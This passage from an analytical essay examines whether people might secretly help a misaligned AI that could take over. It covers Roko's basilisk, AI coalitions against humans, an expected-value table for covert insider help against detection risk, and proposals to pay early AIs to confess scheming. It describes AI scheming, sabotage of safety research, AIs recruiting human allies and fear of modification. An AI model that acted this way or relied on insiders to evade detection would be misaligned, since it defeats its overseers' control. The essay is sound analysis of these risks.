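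The same objections weaken a promise of reward. Rewarding the engineer afterwards cannot cause her earlier silence, and the AI would prefer that she expect a reward it never gives. Rewards may be slightly easier to defend than threats, because Yudkowsky thought people should accept such mutually beneficial trades but ignore blackmail. But he thought even these trades were best left to a trustworthy AI, and the engineer would still need to know far more about how the AI decides than anyone knows now.

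*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* calls the usual reasons for dismissing Roko's basilisk inconclusive. It examines whether knowing about an argument can change what people do. This matters for hedging because a frightened person might help an AI that had no intention of punishing anyone. Roko mentioned one person who had terrible nightmares about the idea. Gwern, a LessWrong user quoted in *Roko's basilisk*, said that only a few members seemed to take it very seriously.

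Yudkowsky made Roko's post famous by deleting it and banning the topic for several years. Many outsiders assumed he had banned it because LessWrong users believed it. The episode shows that people can easily overestimate how many others fear an AI's revenge. They may make the same mistake when they read polls about polite chatbot users.

An engineer who hedged toward a misaligned AI would secretly help a system that her employer was trying to control. Someone who acted on Roko's argument would not be hedging in this strict sense, because she could openly donate to help create an AI that her employer might also want to build.

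### Would an AI want human allies?

A misaligned AI might prefer to work with other AI systems. Some people hope to prevent this by playing misaligned systems off against one another. If their goals conflict with ours, they probably conflict with each other's as well, so each might be willing to betray the rest to humans. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues that they would ally against humans anyway. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

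*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* replies that AI systems that partly share human values would probably form a coalition around humanity, and the others might then form a rival one. The members of each coalition would disagree about much, as in most wartime alliances.

Humans can offer contracts that courts will enforce, while AI systems plotting to break the law have good reason to distrust one another, as revolutionaries often do after they win. But the AIs might not need trust if they could arrange for each to keep some power after the takeover. They may also be better than humans at working out what they could gain from an agreement, and more willing to act on it.

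The engineer would be in a weak position if all her allies were AI systems, because each of them might keep some way to enforce the bargain and she would have none. She would do better if the AI had also allied with a human group, such as a foreign government, because she could deal with people who needed her and might need others like her later. Dealing with a foreign government in this way, however, would be a fairly traditional kind of treason.

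### When a doubtful promise is enough

The expected-value model can show how far a low risk of detection makes up for an unreliable promise. The payoffs are the same as before, including the loyalist's −20 for a hedger whom the winner cheats. Only two numbers change: d, the detection risk, and r, the chance that the AI keeps its promise to an undetected hedger. Hedging is better than loyalty when p, the AI's chance of winning, is greater than

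60d ÷ (22r(1 − d) + 30d).

The table gives the lowest value of p at which hedging beats loyalty. It leaves out open defection.

| Detection risk | Promise 90% reliable | Promise 50% reliable | Promise 10% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 24% |
| 5% | 15% | 25% | 84% |
| 20% | 55% | 81% | never |

If the engineer can help the AI by ignoring a log, with a 1 percent chance of being caught, she might reasonably do so in return for a promise she thinks is probably worthless. If the chance were 5 percent, the same promise would be worth the risk only if she was nearly sure the AI would win. A company could therefore discourage her just by raising the chance of detection from very low to fairly low.

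The model assumes that her help doesn't affect who wins. If the AI has a 30 percent chance of winning, the detection risk is 1 percent and the promise is 10 percent reliable, hedging is worth about 1.1 to her and loyalty is worth 1. If her silence raises the AI's chances to 31 percent, the value of hedging falls to about 0.9 and she should report the log. If the promise were 50 percent reliable, her silence could raise the AI's chances by nearly 15 percentage points before hedging stopped being worthwhile. An engineer who doubts the AI's promise should therefore help only if her help barely improves the AI's chances, but then the AI has little reason to reward her.

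The payoffs fit her situation less well than a wartime official's. Her employer could fire her but not execute her, so −50 probably overstates the harm of detection. A hostile AI's victory could easily be worse for her than −20. That would make protection more valuable, if she could get it, but it would also give her more reason not to help the AI win.

### Disloyalty to humanity

Many sports fans turn down free money if taking it means betting against their own team, and betraying humanity should bother people much more. A French official in 1943 could imagine his family living under the next government whichever side won. But an engineer who hedges toward a misaligned AI might be helping to bring about a world with no place for her children. A promise to protect only her would be a poor reward, and she could not easily tell herself that she was hedging for the sake of others.

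But humanity is a large and vague thing to be loyal to. The engineer doesn't work for humanity, and she has never had to choose between it and anything else. She may feel more loyalty to her company, her country or the model she has worked with for two years. In a survey of AI researchers, a majority said they would oppose their employer's project if the company took no precautions against its model suffering. Someone who thinks the company is mistreating the model might not consider silence a betrayal.

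She might also fear a human winner more than an AI. Davidson compares an AI takeover with one in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power, and leans toward thinking the AI takeover would be less bad. He argues that evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can choose what to reward in an AI and monitor it more closely. He thinks current models are kinder and more honest than most people. People willing to seize power are more likely to be ruthless or vengeful, and a human ruler might hurt people out of sadism. He also expects that an AI capable of taking over would make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human who followed an AI's advice could avoid them too.

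Davidson presents this as a rough research note and gives several reasons why he could be wrong:

- An AI that had taken over would have shown that its developers' methods had failed, at least in part.
- People's values vary, but we know most of them enjoy things like friendship and games. An AI's values are much more uncertain.
- Developers may train future models more on completing tasks and less on being kind and honest. Such an AI might fill the future with efficient activity that no human would value.

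He compares two kinds of takeover and does not suggest helping either. His comparison would not encourage an engineer choosing between AI rule and ordinary democratic government. It could matter more to someone who thought a dictator or a hated rival company was about to use AI to take control. She might see silence as the lesser evil, much as some of Himmler's envoys presented a deal with the West as protection against the Soviet Union.

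A hedger who came to prefer that the AI won would become a partisan. Writers on AI risk have imagined two kinds of human traitor: people who share the AI's aims, and people who care about the AI itself, perhaps because it has been their friend or companion for most of their lives. A devoted friend would need no promise of a reward and might accept risks that no hedger would take. An AI with enough of these friends would have less reason to offer rewards to people who were merely frightened.

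### When the AI has to choose

In proposals for deals with misaligned AI systems, the AI, rather than a person, has to choose between an old power and a new one. An early AI that can't win on its own can side with the humans who control it now or with a later AI that may replace them. Redwood Research suggests that a company could pay the early AI to side with the humans.

In return for payment, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees would pursue the AI's interests within the law and without endangering people. The AI could spend some of the money once the company had checked part of its work. Most of the money would stay invested until humans had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept the agreement.

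The early AI might accept a deal with humans because its alternatives are poor. It expects a more capable model to replace it, and has no guarantee that the new model will share its goals. Humans also have an advantage over the later AI because they already exist and can discuss terms, while the early AI can only guess what a future system would do for it.

It would have many of an official's worries, though. Contact is easy, but the humans can record everything it tells them, and it may not remember what they told it. Showing interest in an offer could reveal that it is misaligned. Peter Salib, a law professor whom Transformer interviewed, points out that if an AI exposes itself, its developers may modify it or keep it from being used. A nervous official offered an amnesty in return for a signed confession would be similarly reluctant.

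The AI would also doubt that the humans would pay. Redwood Research draws on the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why rational parties sometimes fight when both would gain from a settlement. They may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, want something they can't divide, or be unable to commit to an agreement. Redwood Research considers commitment the main obstacle. An AI is not a legal person, so it can't sue the company, and a later government could confiscate its money. The foundation would help because the AI would have to trust the trustees more than the company. The trustees could object if the company cheated, which is part of the court's role in Myerson's model.

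Researchers' habit of deceiving AI systems in safety tests makes their offers harder to believe. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that developers have an especially strong incentive to trick AI systems into revealing their misalignment. One proposal is that companies mark genuine offers with a credible sign of honesty and compensate AI systems they deceive in safety tests. Companies would then have to give up some useful deceptions, or at least never use the sign in a test.

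Transformer describes an early experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it disliked, with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice, to test whether this would stop it from deceiving them. It took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objections to Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models.

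So the offer of a hearing may have mattered more than the payment, or the model may not have valued money as the experimenters expected. Objecting to an unpleasant task is also very different from confessing to a plot. Still, the experiment gives future AI systems one example of humans paying as promised, which could make the next offer slightly more believable.

Payment might also encourage the behaviour it is supposed to expose. Transformer suggests that if a company offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a model might conclude that it should scheme and keep evidence of it.

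These deals could also put a human hedger in more danger. An AI that had agreed to reveal its past misconduct might name the people who had overlooked it, since their names would help prove that its confession was genuine. Like the engineer, the AI would be protecting itself in case its own side lost, so she could hardly object that it had broken its word to her.
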